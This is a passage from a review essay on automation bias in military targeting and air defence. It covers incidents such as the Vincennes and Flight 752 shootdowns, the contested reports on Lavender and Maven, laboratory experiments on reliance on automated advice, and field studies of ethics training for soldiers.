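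The airliner appeared on the Vincennes's radar at 10.47, and the captain decided to fire at 10.51. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Its combat system, Aegis, had automatically given the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to an American aircraft that was landing on a carrier. The captain did not know this. His crew told him the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although Aegis showed it climbing. The officer responsible for air defence could have checked the altitude but did not.

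A nearby frigate, the USS Sides, had the same radar data through a data link. Its captain held his fire because the aircraft was not behaving like a fighter. Of these cases, this one comes closest to having a comparison group, since two crews looked at the same object at the same time. But it is far from a controlled experiment, because the Vincennes was in a gun battle and had Aegis, which the Sides did not. Some senior staff on the Vincennes were also uncomfortable working with the new computers.

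After the Vincennes accident, the US Navy spent seven years studying its human side and redesigned parts of the Aegis display to remove obvious sources of error. Training that only made operators more suspicious of computers would not have helped the Vincennes crew, who needed to believe the altitude on the screen. Bode and Watts blame the complexity and speed of the operator's job in all these cases, as Bode does in her later work. Bode went on to lead the AutoPractices project, so their study is not independent support for the toolkit.

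### When nobody answers the request for approval

On 8 January 2020, an Iranian air defence crew shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 over Tehran. Iran had put its air defences on the highest alert, and the crew had received several warnings of incoming cruise missiles. According to the Iranian account that Bode and Watts cite, the operator asked for permission to fire but could not get through because of jamming or heavy network traffic. He had about ten seconds to act and fired without permission.

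If this account is accurate, the operator tried to follow an approval rule, but the rule failed because he treated silence as permission. In the command setup that Assaad and Hepworth imagined, the system took no action without a reply. That default would have saved the airliner, but it might have killed the crew if the object had been a cruise missile.

The evidence is weaker than for the Patriot because it comes largely from an Iranian general whose own forces had fired the missile, after other officials had denied that a missile was involved. Blaming a failed radio link and one operator's mistake may have suited the people who had kept the airspace open to civilian flights. The accident still resembles the loss of the Tornado in that both missile crews lacked a wider picture of the air traffic around them. The same was probably true in eastern Ukraine in 2014, when a Buk missile launcher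 operating on its own shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 and killed 298 people.

These problems also occur with newer equipment. On 21 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from the American carrier Harry S. Truman and narrowly missed another. *Five minutes of chaos*, by Seck, describes the navy's 152-page investigation, which traced the accident to a rapid series of missteps after a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. The navy had a code word, "Bittersweet", for warning of possible friendly fire, but commanders saw what was about to happen too late to use it.

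### Conflicting accounts of Lavender in Gaza

When an aircraft is shot down, there is usually an inquiry, with wreckage and radar recordings to examine, but an air strike on the wrong house may leave no public trace of the software that recommended it. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) reviews the reported uses of such software in Gaza, in Ukraine and by the United States up to September 2024. It draws on research, policy reports and journalism, and warns that outsiders can rarely establish what part the software played in a particular attack.

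The most serious allegations concern Israel's use of Lavender, a system that reportedly identified people as suspected militants. In April 2024, the magazine +972 and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call published testimony from anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. The officers alleged that analysts often approved Lavender's suggestions within seconds, after checking little more than whether the target was a man. They said the army knew that some people on the list had only a loose connection to armed groups, or none, and accepted these errors. They also described advance permission to kill a certain number of civilians in an attack on even a junior militant.

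The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify people as terrorists. It described the system as a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence. It said its procedures required analysts to examine each target independently and commanders to weigh the expected civilian harm in each attack.

The military and the officers flatly disagree about what the software was for. They may disagree less about the review, because the military was describing its rules and the officers were describing what they said happened on shift. If the rules didn't specify how long the required independent examination should take or which files the analyst must open, a check of a few seconds might satisfy them.

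Neither account settles the matter. Readers cannot tell how many units or months the officers' testimony represents, and the denial comes from the accused organisation. Logs of how long operators spent on each review and which files they opened would help, especially if an independent investigator could compare them with what the army later learned about the people it had attacked.

A better review would address only some of the officers' allegations. If commanders had already decided to accept a number of civilian deaths to kill a low-ranking militant, an analyst could identify him and count his neighbours correctly and still approve the attack.

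### What officials have confirmed about Maven

The United States acknowledges using AI in targeting. The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017, at first to help analysts find objects in drone video. In February 2024, a US Central Command official told Bloomberg that the technology had helped find targets for recent air strikes in the Middle East, and that people checked its output.

This confirms that the armed forces used the software in combat and had some form of human review, but it does not show how well the review worked. To judge that, outsiders would need to know how many wrong recommendations the analysts caught. The Pentagon did not include such figures when it gave its assurance in 2026 that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

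Nadibaidze and colleagues point out that faster and larger-scale targeting could bring humanitarian as well as military benefits. Software that shows civilians near a target might lead a commander to cancel an attack. The public would probably never hear about it, because there would be no strike to report and the intelligence would remain secret. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from press reports whether AI-assisted targeting goes wrong more often than targeting without it.

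### Why some rules held and others gave way

Lack of time contributed to most of the accidents, but extra time was not always enough. The Iranian operator had ten seconds, the Patriot crew had a minute and the captain of the Vincennes had about four minutes. That was long enough for somebody on the Vincennes to read the aircraft's altitude off a screen, but nobody did, because the crew was busy with a surface battle and had already decided what the aircraft was.

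Patriot crews had the opposite problem, boredom, for most of their shift. An American general described their work to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". A rule requiring operators to stay alert does little about the boredom. Shorter shifts or regular practice might do more, though none of these inquiries tested either.

Commanders' expectations also affected how people used the rules. The Vincennes crew had permission to shoot early because the Stark's crew had waited too long. After the Patriot shootdowns, the pressure was to hold fire, and the air force removed the crews' permission to fire altogether. In each case, the authorities corrected the last mistake and made the opposite one more likely. A ministry that counted only wrongful attacks would consider the Patriot change a complete success, even if a ballistic missile then got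 through.

The air force's restriction worked because a Patriot crew could no longer fire on its own authority, whatever it believed. The standby rule left the system in automatic mode, so one misunderstood order defeated it. The captain of the Sides was under no such restriction and judged the aircraft correctly. His decision is on record only because another ship fired at the same airliner. Other crews have presumably been right to doubt a computer's warning and hold their fire, but nobody had a reason to investigate those decisions without an accident nearby.

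## Controlled experiments on reliance, training and interface design

In a laboratory, researchers can record every decision an operator makes, including the correct ones that accident investigators rarely hear about. They can also give two groups the same machine with the same faults and vary one thing between them, such as a warning about automation bias. None of the experiments below used the AutoPractices Project's toolkit, but several tested measures it recommends. Most of the participants were students or online volunteers, and much of the work on remedies dates from the 1990s.

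### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest of these experiments, with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country or an enemy, from features such as the shape of its tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more, with seven or ten seconds for each aircraft. In most rounds, they then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had finished its testing, and whether its advice was correct.

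Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. The advice agreed with them about half the time by chance, and few people change an answer that has just been confirmed. So participants probably changed their answer in somewhat under half of the rounds where the advice disagreed with them.

Following the advice was not necessarily a mistake. On average, participants had identified only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice. The experiment is more useful for comparing groups of participants. The chance of changing an answer after AI advice was about 20% among those who knew least about AI, 25% among those with a moderate background in it and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that people who know a little about AI are overconfident about it, as beginners often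 are.

If the researchers are right, a short introduction to AI could make some operators more trusting without improving their judgment. But the differences are small, and the researchers compared people who already had different backgrounds instead of training anyone.

### West Point cadets and civilians of the same age

For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university.

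In the easier rounds, participants could check the aircraft against a guide. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that when the AI's advice was wrong in these rounds, cadets had an 8.3% chance of following it and the civilians had an 18.2% chance. The paper also reports figures of 3.9% and 9.0%. These are lower apparently because they are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right.

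The paper reports that both groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4% of rounds for cadets and 45.1% for civilians. This result is doubtful because the paper seems to count rounds in which the AI merely confirmed a cadet's correct answer, and a cadet who keeps a correct answer has not rejected anything. The cadets did five easier rounds each, and an AI gave advice in four rounds out of nine, which makes about 524 easier rounds with AI advice, close to the 516 the paper counts. Kahn and colleagues also warn that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own first answer.

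Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in testing, while civilians changed theirs about as often in both cases. This suggests that some users will act on test results, which is encouraging for toolkits that recommend developers share them with users.

West Point's training may not have caused the difference. The cadets were better at the task from the start, getting 77% of practice aircraft right, compared with 52% for the civilians. More of them were men, and more studied science or engineering. They also took the test three years later than the civilians, when AI was far more familiar. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, sex, age and background in AI, but the cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point.

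### A robot with random opinions

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much more deference in a simulated drone mission. They tested 135 students in a laboratory and then 423 volunteers online. Each participant saw eight aerial pictures, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians and shown for about two-thirds of a second. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant could reconsider before choosing whether to fire a missile. The robot disagreed with the participant half the time, at random.

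When the robot disagreed with them, the students reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases and the online volunteers in 67.3%. The students' initial answers were right in 72.1% of all rounds, but after a disagreement only 53.8% of their final answers were right. The volunteers' accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, which is worse than guessing. The robot had told both groups beforehand that it could make mistakes, and the researchers had shown them pictures of children to make them take the decisions seriously.

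However, participants had no way to check the robot's opinion. The symbol was gone, and nobody told them afterwards whether they had been right. They had only a blurred memory to rely on, whereas an analyst who ignores available drone video is neglecting evidence. Those who deferred to the robot had also been less sure of their first answer, rating their confidence at about 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who kept their answer. Taking a second opinion when unsure is reasonable unless there is reason to suspect that the opinion is random. The result therefore supports the toolkit's advice to provide independent sources more than it shows that people are careless.

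The robot's appearance made little difference. A life-sized robot in the room had no more influence than a projected one. Online, participants reversed 67.9% of their identifications when a talking humanoid disagreed with them and 65.1% when a plain machine disagreed through a text box.

People may resist a machine more when the question is moral. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of a military dilemma, several participants with a robot adviser wrote that a computer could not understand right and wrong, and none described following it blindly. But these are self-reports, and people can be influenced by advice without noticing. The resistance also may not extend to factual questions. An analyst who would never let software decide whether civilian deaths were excessive might still accept its count of the people in a house.

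### Errors that only appear with an automated aid

Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA on research with the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and others, describes an experiment on people who could easily have checked an automated aid. Eighty students flew a simple simulated aircraft. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or they passed a point on the map. Half had the aid, which announced these events and indicated which button to press. The researchers told them that the gauges and map were always right but the aid could be wrong. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave false instructions on another six.

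The students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six false instructions, although checking the relevant gauge would have shown that each was false.

Yet they did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 events compared with 84 for the students who worked without help. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a similar benefit in a 2023 study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn ligaments in knee scans. With an AI, their accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%, and automation bias accounted for almost half of the remaining mistakes. An army that withdrew its software to eliminate automation bias might therefore make more errors of other kinds.

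### A warning helped more than an order to verify

In a second experiment, Skitka tested remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. The researchers told one group that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and another that they must. A third group also had to check, but first learned about automation bias and the two kinds of error it causes. Half of all the students also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid.

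| Training | False instructions obeyed, out of six |
|---|---|
| Students could check | 3.84 |
| Students must check | 3.31 |
| Students must check and learned about automation bias | 2.59 |

Learning about the bias reduced these errors by about a third. Neither an instruction to check nor an on-screen reminder had a reliable effect by itself. This is evidence against relying on guidance that only tells operators to verify recommendations, or on software that reminds them with a label.

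None of the remedies reduced the number of missed events, which averaged 1.85 out of six. A likely reason is that a false instruction can make people suspicious, but nothing prompted the students to look for the events they missed. They had to keep scanning every gauge while steering with the joystick. By the same reasoning, a lecture on automation bias might help an analyst question the warehouse recommendation but do little to make the analyst look for a school that the map doesn't show.

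The students took the test straight after their training, so the experiment cannot show whether the effect would last a month. Skitka also does not report whether the warned students ignored more of the correct instructions. If they did, they may simply have become more suspicious.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Skitka's result is compatible with that if "prevent" means eliminate, since even the warned students followed 43% of the false instructions. There is some support for using training to reduce these errors, but none for telling commanders that trained analysts are immune.

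### Watching the machine fail

In a small experiment by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, experience of failure had the opposite pattern of effects. Twenty-four people ran a simulated industrial process with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, the aid failed to raise an alarm for some participants, while the researchers only told the others that it might fail.

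Participants who had experienced missed alarms later monitored the process more carefully and overlooked fewer faults, but they were no better at rejecting a wrong diagnosis. They had learned that the alarms could fail but did not apply that lesson to the diagnoses, although both came from the same aid. Bahner and colleagues' experiment could have been too small to detect a modest improvement in rejecting wrong diagnoses, so its evidence for no improvement there is weaker than its evidence for better monitoring.

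Taken with Skitka's result, this suggests that analysts on a targeting course should practise on some wrong recommendations and some cases where the software omits a needed warning. The imaginary course in the AutoPractices example included only a wrong recommendation, in its bakery case.

Parasuraman and Manzey found that ordinary practice does not cure complacency, which affects experts as well as beginners. A system that usually works may even encourage it. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. *Misuse of automation*, by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, reports an experiment on a similar control task that varied how long people used an aid before it failed, and whether that was its first or second failure. Bad experiences had stronger effects than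 good ones. To keep analysts alert, an army can regularly show them failures in exercises without making its software worse.

### Holding someone accountable

Military guidance almost always requires an identifiable person to remain accountable. This requirement has legal and moral value even if it doesn't make people check more carefully, and the evidence that it does is mixed.

*Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, reports one of the few experiments to test a remedy on people trained for the task, in this case pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits. Making some pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. The researchers later reanalysed the data and found a difference among pilots who said they felt accountable, whichever group they had been in. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues,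 1996) also traced the benefit to people who perceived themselves as accountable. In Skitka's first experiment, students who thought the aid had taken over some of their responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

These findings are consistent with each other, but those about feelings don't show cause and effect. Conscientious pilots may both feel more responsible and check more often. If so, a commander could not make other pilots as careful by adding a signature line to a form.

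Other results are mixed. BrainFacts describes a hiring experiment in which reminding people that the final decision was theirs did not help. Wilkins, in an Arizona State University thesis, credits accountability with better performance in two experiments, from 2000 and 2017, but notes that there is little research on accountability between people and automation. The effect probably also depends on what people are accountable for. For example, an analyst whose superior asks only how many targets were approved that night has a reason to check less.

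### Two people at the same screen

The pairs in Skitka's second experiment made as many errors of both kinds as the students who worked alone. In each pair, one student flew the aircraft and pressed all the buttons. The other shared responsibility for watching the gauges and did multiplication problems to imitate a co-pilot's other duties. Skitka had thought that a second person might help, but also knew of research on social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group. In one earlier experiment, people watching a screen for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone.

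This is a reason not to assume that two people in a room make a system safer. But it is not a fair test of the two-analyst rule in the warehouse example, where each analyst had to reach a decision separately and enter a reason, and either could veto the target. Skitka's co-pilots could not press a button and had arithmetic to do. A useful experiment would compare both arrangements with a single analyst, to see whether the second person is worth the extra time. If two people each spend twenty minutes on every high-risk target, thirty targets take twenty working hours instead of ten.

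### Designs that make people think first

Interface designers have tried to make users slower to accept recommendations. Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested "cognitive forcing functions", features that push people to reason for themselves before they accept advice. Holbrook and colleagues describe the task in that study as planning healthy meals, and they suggest two such features for life-and-death decisions. The software could make users deliberate before it shows its recommendation, or show it only if they ask.

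The forcing designs reduced over-reliance more than designs that simply displayed an explanation. However, people tended to trust and prefer the systems with which they performed less well, so a ministry that chose an interface by asking which one analysts liked might choose the wrong one. People who enjoy demanding mental work benefited most, so it is unclear how much the same design would help a tired analyst who does not enjoy such work.

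Asking people to decide before they see the advice is one way to make them think. All participants in the aircraft experiments and the drone simulation did this, and Holbrook's participants still deferred to the advice in most disagreements. People can therefore often defer even after deciding first, but these experiments cannot show whether deciding first helped, because no group saw the advice before deciding.

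A person's first judgement may not be fully independent if they have used the AI before. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* describes three experiments in which people classified images with a biased AI. In the third, participants kept making the AI's errors after the researchers took it away. An analyst who has used the same targeting software for a year may similarly repeat its mistakes when judging without it.

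In practice, an analyst also cannot judge the warehouse before the software has picked it out from thousands of buildings. The software could instead show it among several other buildings without marking the one it had flagged, and the analyst would assess each one. This would test the evidence more strictly, but analysts would spend much of their shift studying buildings of no military interest.

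These results give less support to forced delay, though it is easier to arrange. Holbrook's participants could take as long as they liked over each picture, but more time could not help them recall a symbol they had forgotten. None of these experiments compared a twenty-minute check with a five-minute one, so they offer no basis for choosing either figure.

### Explanations and the effort of disagreeing

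When software explains a wrong recommendation, the explanation can make it more convincing. Kahn and colleagues, drawing on a 2025 review of the research, warn that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. The designs that worked best encouraged users to verify the answer independently.

In the hiring experiment described by BrainFacts, for example, showing candidates' ratings on several factors helped people more than showing a single overall score. The equivalent for the analyst would be a screen showing the phone tracks and the times of each visit to the warehouse, which the analyst could compare with the drone video. A sentence saying that the man "moves like a member of a rocket crew" gives the analyst much less to test.

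The amount of work needed to disagree also matters. In *Bias in the Loop*, an experiment on checking AI suggestions, some participants only had to flag an error, while others also had to type in the correct value. Those with the extra step made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions. Many forms in real organisations also add work to disagreeing, by requiring a justification from anyone who departs from the recommendation. The software in the warehouse example instead required a reason for approving a target, where a mistake would be harder to undo.

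Participants' attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than their age or other personal characteristics did. Sceptics found more errors and were more accurate overall, so they were not simply rejecting everything in this task. This does not mean that training people to be sceptical would make them equally accurate.

### How toolkit practices match the experiments

The table pairs recommendations from the AutoPractices toolkit or similar guidance with the closest experiment. A practice may still be useful even if the experiment showed no effect, since most of these experiments were small and tested only one version of the practice.

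| Practice | Closest experiment | What improved | What did not | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teach operators about automation bias | Skitka | Students obeyed a third fewer false instructions | Missed events | No later test |
| Tell or prompt operators to verify | Skitka | Nothing measurable | Both kinds of error | May give false reassurance |
| Practise with system failures | Bahner and colleagues | Fewer overlooked faults | Acceptance of wrong diagnoses | 24 participants |
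| Make people accountable | Mosier and colleagues | Nothing significant | Pilots' errors | Feeling accountable may matter more than being told |
| Have several people review | Skitka | Nothing measurable | Both kinds of error | A second person's time; reviews were not independent |
| Make users think before accepting advice | Buçinca and colleagues | Less over-reliance than with explanations | Smaller benefit for people who dislike mental effort | Users liked it less |
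| Show the data behind a recommendation | Hiring experiment described by BrainFacts | Separate ratings helped more than one score | Stressing responsibility did not help | Not a military task |
| Tell users how well the system is tested | Kahn and colleagues | Cadets relied more on the better-tested adviser | Civilians hardly distinguished | Cadets and civilians differed in other ways |

These experiments leave much of the AutoPractices toolkit untested. They do not test risk thresholds, a fixed minimum checking time, adaptive interfaces, abort controls or logs of the targeting process. They also do not test feedback between users and developers, or the documentation channels that Bode recommended to states.

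Some of these would be easy to study. Researchers could tell half the analysts that the software records which files they open, and see whether that half opens more files than the other. Risk thresholds would be much harder to study, because an experiment would have to simulate officials making a decision months before it affects operators.

### Students in place of targeting crews

The cadets' results suggest that experiments on the general public may exaggerate how often military personnel would follow bad advice, since people who can do a task well need less help. But the cadets were not yet officers, and their task took seconds, which made it more like air defence than the work of an analyst who has an afternoon to examine a warehouse.

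Professional experience does not guarantee protection from automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey found the bias in experts and in teams, and the pilots in Mosier's experiment did not improve when researchers made them accountable. These results, together with those from the cadets, suggest that trained crews will differ from students in how many errors they make, but give no reason to assume that they will make none.

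As in military simulators, low stakes could affect the results in either direction. The cadets earned a bonus of at most 0.1% of their course marks for taking part, and a bored student may accept advice just to finish. In war, fear of killing civilians might make an analyst more careful, while fear of letting a rocket crew escape might make the same analyst approve too quickly. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that their task, despite its pictures of children, was not particularly stressful.

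Short sessions probably hide some of people's over-reliance on automated aids. In Skitka's first experiment, students flew for little more than an hour, and the aid failed on 12 of 100 events. They underestimated its reliability, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. Even though they expected so many failures, they still missed events and obeyed false instructions. Analysts whose software seldom fails may do worse.

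Kahn and colleagues want similar experiments with non-commissioned officers, mid-career officers and other branches of the armed forces. They also propose laboratory experiments with whole teams, because testing individuals cannot reveal every cause of over-reliance. For example, an analyst who approves a wrong target may simply be following the unit's standing procedures, which may require more trust in the software than its accuracy justifies.

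## Field studies of guidance: soldiers, surgeons and software engineers

Nobody appears to have published a field trial comparing the conduct of crews or design teams that used a military AI toolkit with the conduct of those that did not. The nearest evidence comes from other guidance and training used in real work. Soldiers in Iraq took a short ethics course, hospitals adopted a surgical checklist, and professional bodies and companies gave software engineers codes of ethics and AI-ethics toolkits.

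### An Australian company's targeting software

The closest example of a military AI toolkit in use comes from Athena AI, a small Australian company. Its software looks for people and objects that forces are not allowed to attack, such as surrendering or injured people, and alerts the operator. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company applied the Australian method of the same name.

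A former military lawyer wrote scenarios in which someone had to make a difficult decision on limited intelligence. Philosophers, lawyers and human-factors specialists then worked out with the developers how software could support the law. The result was a 70-page legal and ethical framework, which the team reviews every six months. The team also kept a table of ethical risks that listed what to do about each one, who was responsible and the deadline, and revisited it at every project milestone.

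A toolkit's advice can therefore become part of a company's procedures, the second step toward fewer wrongful attacks. Whether operators then act differently is still unknown. The project made "improved ethical decision making" a core performance indicator, but Roberson and colleagues give no figures for it, and independent testing of how people perform with the software was part of the continuing work.

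The order of events also weakens the case as a test. The project began in 2018 and held its workshops in 2019, while the toolkit came out in 2021 and drew partly on the project's own methods, so the case does not show a company changing course after adopting a finished document. One of the paper's authors worked for the company and two had helped to write the toolkit, so they had reasons to present it favourably. Even so, they concluded that responsible design in defence would need mandates, for instance in purchasing and testing.

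*What is the AI system for?*, a British teaching card, describes a team that consulted the defence ministry's ethical risk toolkit before assessing a helmet whose sensors link the wearer to an AI system. The example is meant for teaching and does not measure conduct.

### Ninety minutes of ethics training in Iraq

In army surveys in 2006 and 2007, 13% to 14% of American soldiers in Iraq admitted damaging or destroying private property unnecessarily. Only about a third said they would report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant. The general in charge of one division then ordered ethics training for everyone under his command.

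The course took 60 to 90 minutes. Soldiers had complained that ordinary slide briefings didn't work, so the division had senior leaders teach the leaders directly below them, who taught their own subordinates, and so on down to the newest private. Small groups watched clips from films such as *Platoon* and *Black Hawk Down*. Their leader then used a script to discuss how much force is excessive when a unit searches a village after a battle, or how to tell whether a child is a combatant.

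*Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) compares anonymous surveys from one brigade of about 3,500 soldiers before and after ethics training. A random sample of 397 soldiers answered in August 2007, three to four months into a 15-month deployment. The training took place that winter, and a second random sample of 421 answered three to four months later. Each group described its conduct over roughly three months.

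| What soldiers reported | Before | After | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulted or cursed non-combatants in their presence | 29.7% | 20.7% | Yes |
| Damaged or destroyed private property unnecessarily | 13.6% | 5.0% | Yes |
| Hit or kicked a non-combatant unnecessarily | 6.1% | 3.3% | No |
| Saw a unit member mistreat a non-combatant | 8.6% | 2.9% | Yes |
| Unit members "modify" the rules of engagement | 6.6% | 4.5% | No |
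| Unit members "ignore" the rules of engagement | 3.3% | 2.6% | No |
| Would report a unit member for mistreating a non-combatant | 36.0% | 58.9% | Yes |

These are large changes for such a short course, particularly in the willingness to report. Answers to the two questions closest to targeting, which were about the rules of engagement, barely changed. Few soldiers had reported violations of these rules in the first place, so a sample of this size could easily have missed a real improvement.

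Before the training, 34 soldiers said they had seen a comrade mistreat a non-combatant, and 20 said they had stopped a comrade from doing so. Afterwards, 12 said they had seen mistreatment and 12 said they had stopped it. Soldiers may have become more willing to intervene, but the survey did not link the two answers, so the 12 who saw mistreatment may not be the same people as the 12 who intervened.

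The division trained everyone, so there was no comparison group. Warner and colleagues argue that time alone is unlikely to explain the improvement, since soldiers elsewhere in Iraq behaved worse the longer they had been there. The second sample had also seen somewhat more combat, which should have made its conduct worse. But the combat comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. The paper describes the combat questions as covering the deployment, and the second group had been in Iraq about three times as long as the first, yet almost the same share had been attacked or ambushed (51% against 50%). If the questions did cover the whole deployment, the months after the training may have been quieter, which could have reduced misconduct even without the course.

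The survey also relied on self-reports, collected a few months after the soldiers' own commanders had told them which answers were right. Anonymity reduces the fear of punishment, but does less to reduce the wish to give a respectable answer. Some soldiers may also have answered carelessly, ticking "agree" all the way down the page. Between 52% and 62% agreed with each of nine statements about the course, even though eight were favourable and the ninth was that the training gave the impression that all soldiers were committing ethical violations.

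Combat experience predicted misconduct better than anything else in the survey. Each additional point on a 45-point scale of combat experiences raised the odds that a soldier had mistreated civilians or their property by about 7%, so ten more points roughly doubled the odds. Post-traumatic stress made no difference once the researchers took combat into account. An analyst at a headquarters may have no combat experience, so would need a course about different pressures, such as a queue of unreviewed targets.

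### Whether training in the law changes conduct

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which teaches humanitarian law to soldiers around the world, has changed its mind about how to teach it. In 2004 its researchers recommended that armies make the law part of their orders and training and punish violations. They advised instructors to treat the law as a legal and political matter and leave morality out, because soldiers' values shift with the war they are fighting. The ICRC's 2018 study, *The Roots of Restraint in War* by Terry and McQuinn, concluded that law works better together with the values behind it, and that soldiers who see sparing civilians as part of their identity need less supervision.

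Bell (2024), in *Can IHL training influence military conduct in war*, compared intensive and lighter training among 1,126 trainee US Army officers. The intensive training was the four-year course at West Point, and the lighter training was either a part-time programme at civilian universities or a three-month officer school. Bell surveyed trainees at the beginning or end of their course and asked, for example, whether they would put their own unit at risk to limit civilian deaths.

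At the start, trainees on all three courses were undecided or put their unit first. Those finishing the lighter courses answered much the same way, while West Point cadets at the end of their training put civilians first. The lighter courses did affect answers to easier questions, where protecting civilians would sacrifice some military advantage but no comrades' lives. An earlier study of cadets, *Combatant socialization and norms of restraint* (Bell, 2022), also concluded that intensive training may be needed to make soldiers accept more danger for the sake of civilians.

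Ordinary students showed no such shift between the beginning and end of university, so growing up probably does not explain the change in the cadets. But nobody assigned the cadets to West Point at random, and four years at a military academy involve much more than lessons in the law. Some cadets who disagreed with the academy's values may also have left before the second survey.

To get closer to behaviour in war, Bell asked veterans of Iraq and Afghanistan about the officers who had led them. Veterans said that West Point graduates enforced the law of war more than other officers, though they were no stricter about other rules. The graduates also seemed to put more emphasis on ethics and on protecting civilians, but neither difference was statistically significant. Units whose leaders talked about protecting civilians as the right thing to do were much more likely to have made it a priority.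 However, the same veteran answered both questions, so someone with fond memories of a commander might have rated both the commander and the unit highly.

Terry and McQuinn also cite Bell's analysis of conflict data from the two wars, which found that units led by officers with more intensive training used less violence against civilians, even after adjusting for the officers' ability to lead in combat. This is better evidence than a questionnaire because it is based on what units did. But officers with more intensive training may also have differed from the others in other ways, and Bell's employer, the ICRC, has an interest in finding that training works.

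There is also contrary evidence. Good Authority's *Australia discovered that its special forces committed war crimes in Afghanistan* notes that Australian forces already made extensive efforts to teach ethics and the law of war. Regular troops appear to have obeyed the law, but the special forces did not. Terry and McQuinn observed that loyalty among comrades is strongest in such small units, which operate far from headquarters. This loyalty can support official rules or lead people to shield one another from them.

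Joyce (2021), in *Mixed Messages*, studied foreign armies that the United States had trained and found that the training often did not lead them to respect human rights. She argues that the lessons can conflict, because American instructors teach officers both to respect human rights and to obey the civilian government, which may order them to abuse people. An analyst trained to check targets carefully could face a milder version of this conflict if the commander wants forty targets by morning.

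Some training may do harm. Siedlik and colleagues surveyed 55 new US Marines three times over six weeks, during a programme that combines martial arts with lessons in ethics. As training went on, the Marines became more willing to act unethically and to excuse others who did. The study had no comparison group, so the cause could have been the martial arts, the lessons or recruit training in general.

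### Colleagues, lawyers and lack of sleep

For the 2018 Red Cross study, Bell surveyed 409 Australian and 1,030 Philippine soldiers. In one experiment, Bell asked Australians to advise their commander whether to attack a bomb-maker in a residential area, where an attack would probably kill civilians. Some learned that the unit's legal officer considered the attack unlawful, others that most of their unit thought it unethical, and others both. Officers were most reluctant to attack when they had heard both objections, and they responded more strongly than other ranks to either one.

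In another experiment, the share of comrades who objected was 25%, 50% or 75%. Opinions shifted towards restraint as the share grew, but additional objectors had less effect beyond half. This suggests that a ministry's course need not convince everyone, although the soldiers were only answering a question about an imaginary attack.

Soldiers in both armies also valued instructors who had faced hard choices on operations and could explain them. They rated military lawyers poorly as teachers because the lawyers lacked combat experience, although junior Philippine soldiers rated civilian lawyers from the Red Cross highly. For a course on targeting software, an analyst who had once approved a bad target might be a more persuasive teacher than an expert on the algorithm.

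People who know the rules may still break them when they are tired. At Australia's Royal Military College, instructors kept cadets short of sleep and food for a week and then tried to involve them in simulated unlawful acts, and many went along. Back in the classroom, the cadets heard anonymised recordings of themselves. They were shocked, and said nothing else had taught them as much. The college has since added training under stress to its ethics programme.

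Norwegian researchers published an even harsher test in 2001. After several nights without sleep, 44 cadets were ordered to attack a camp that they believed contained dummies. The figures were living people, who started to move before the order to fire. Instructors had secretly disabled the weapons. Twenty-six cadets tried to shoot, including 11 who had noticed something odd. Of the 18 who held their fire, 16 had realised that the people were alive, but only one tried to warn the others.

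That silence matters more than the shooting for the two-analyst rule in the warehouse example. An exhausted analyst who doubts a target may keep quiet, so requiring each analyst to approve separately is safer than relying on somebody to speak up.

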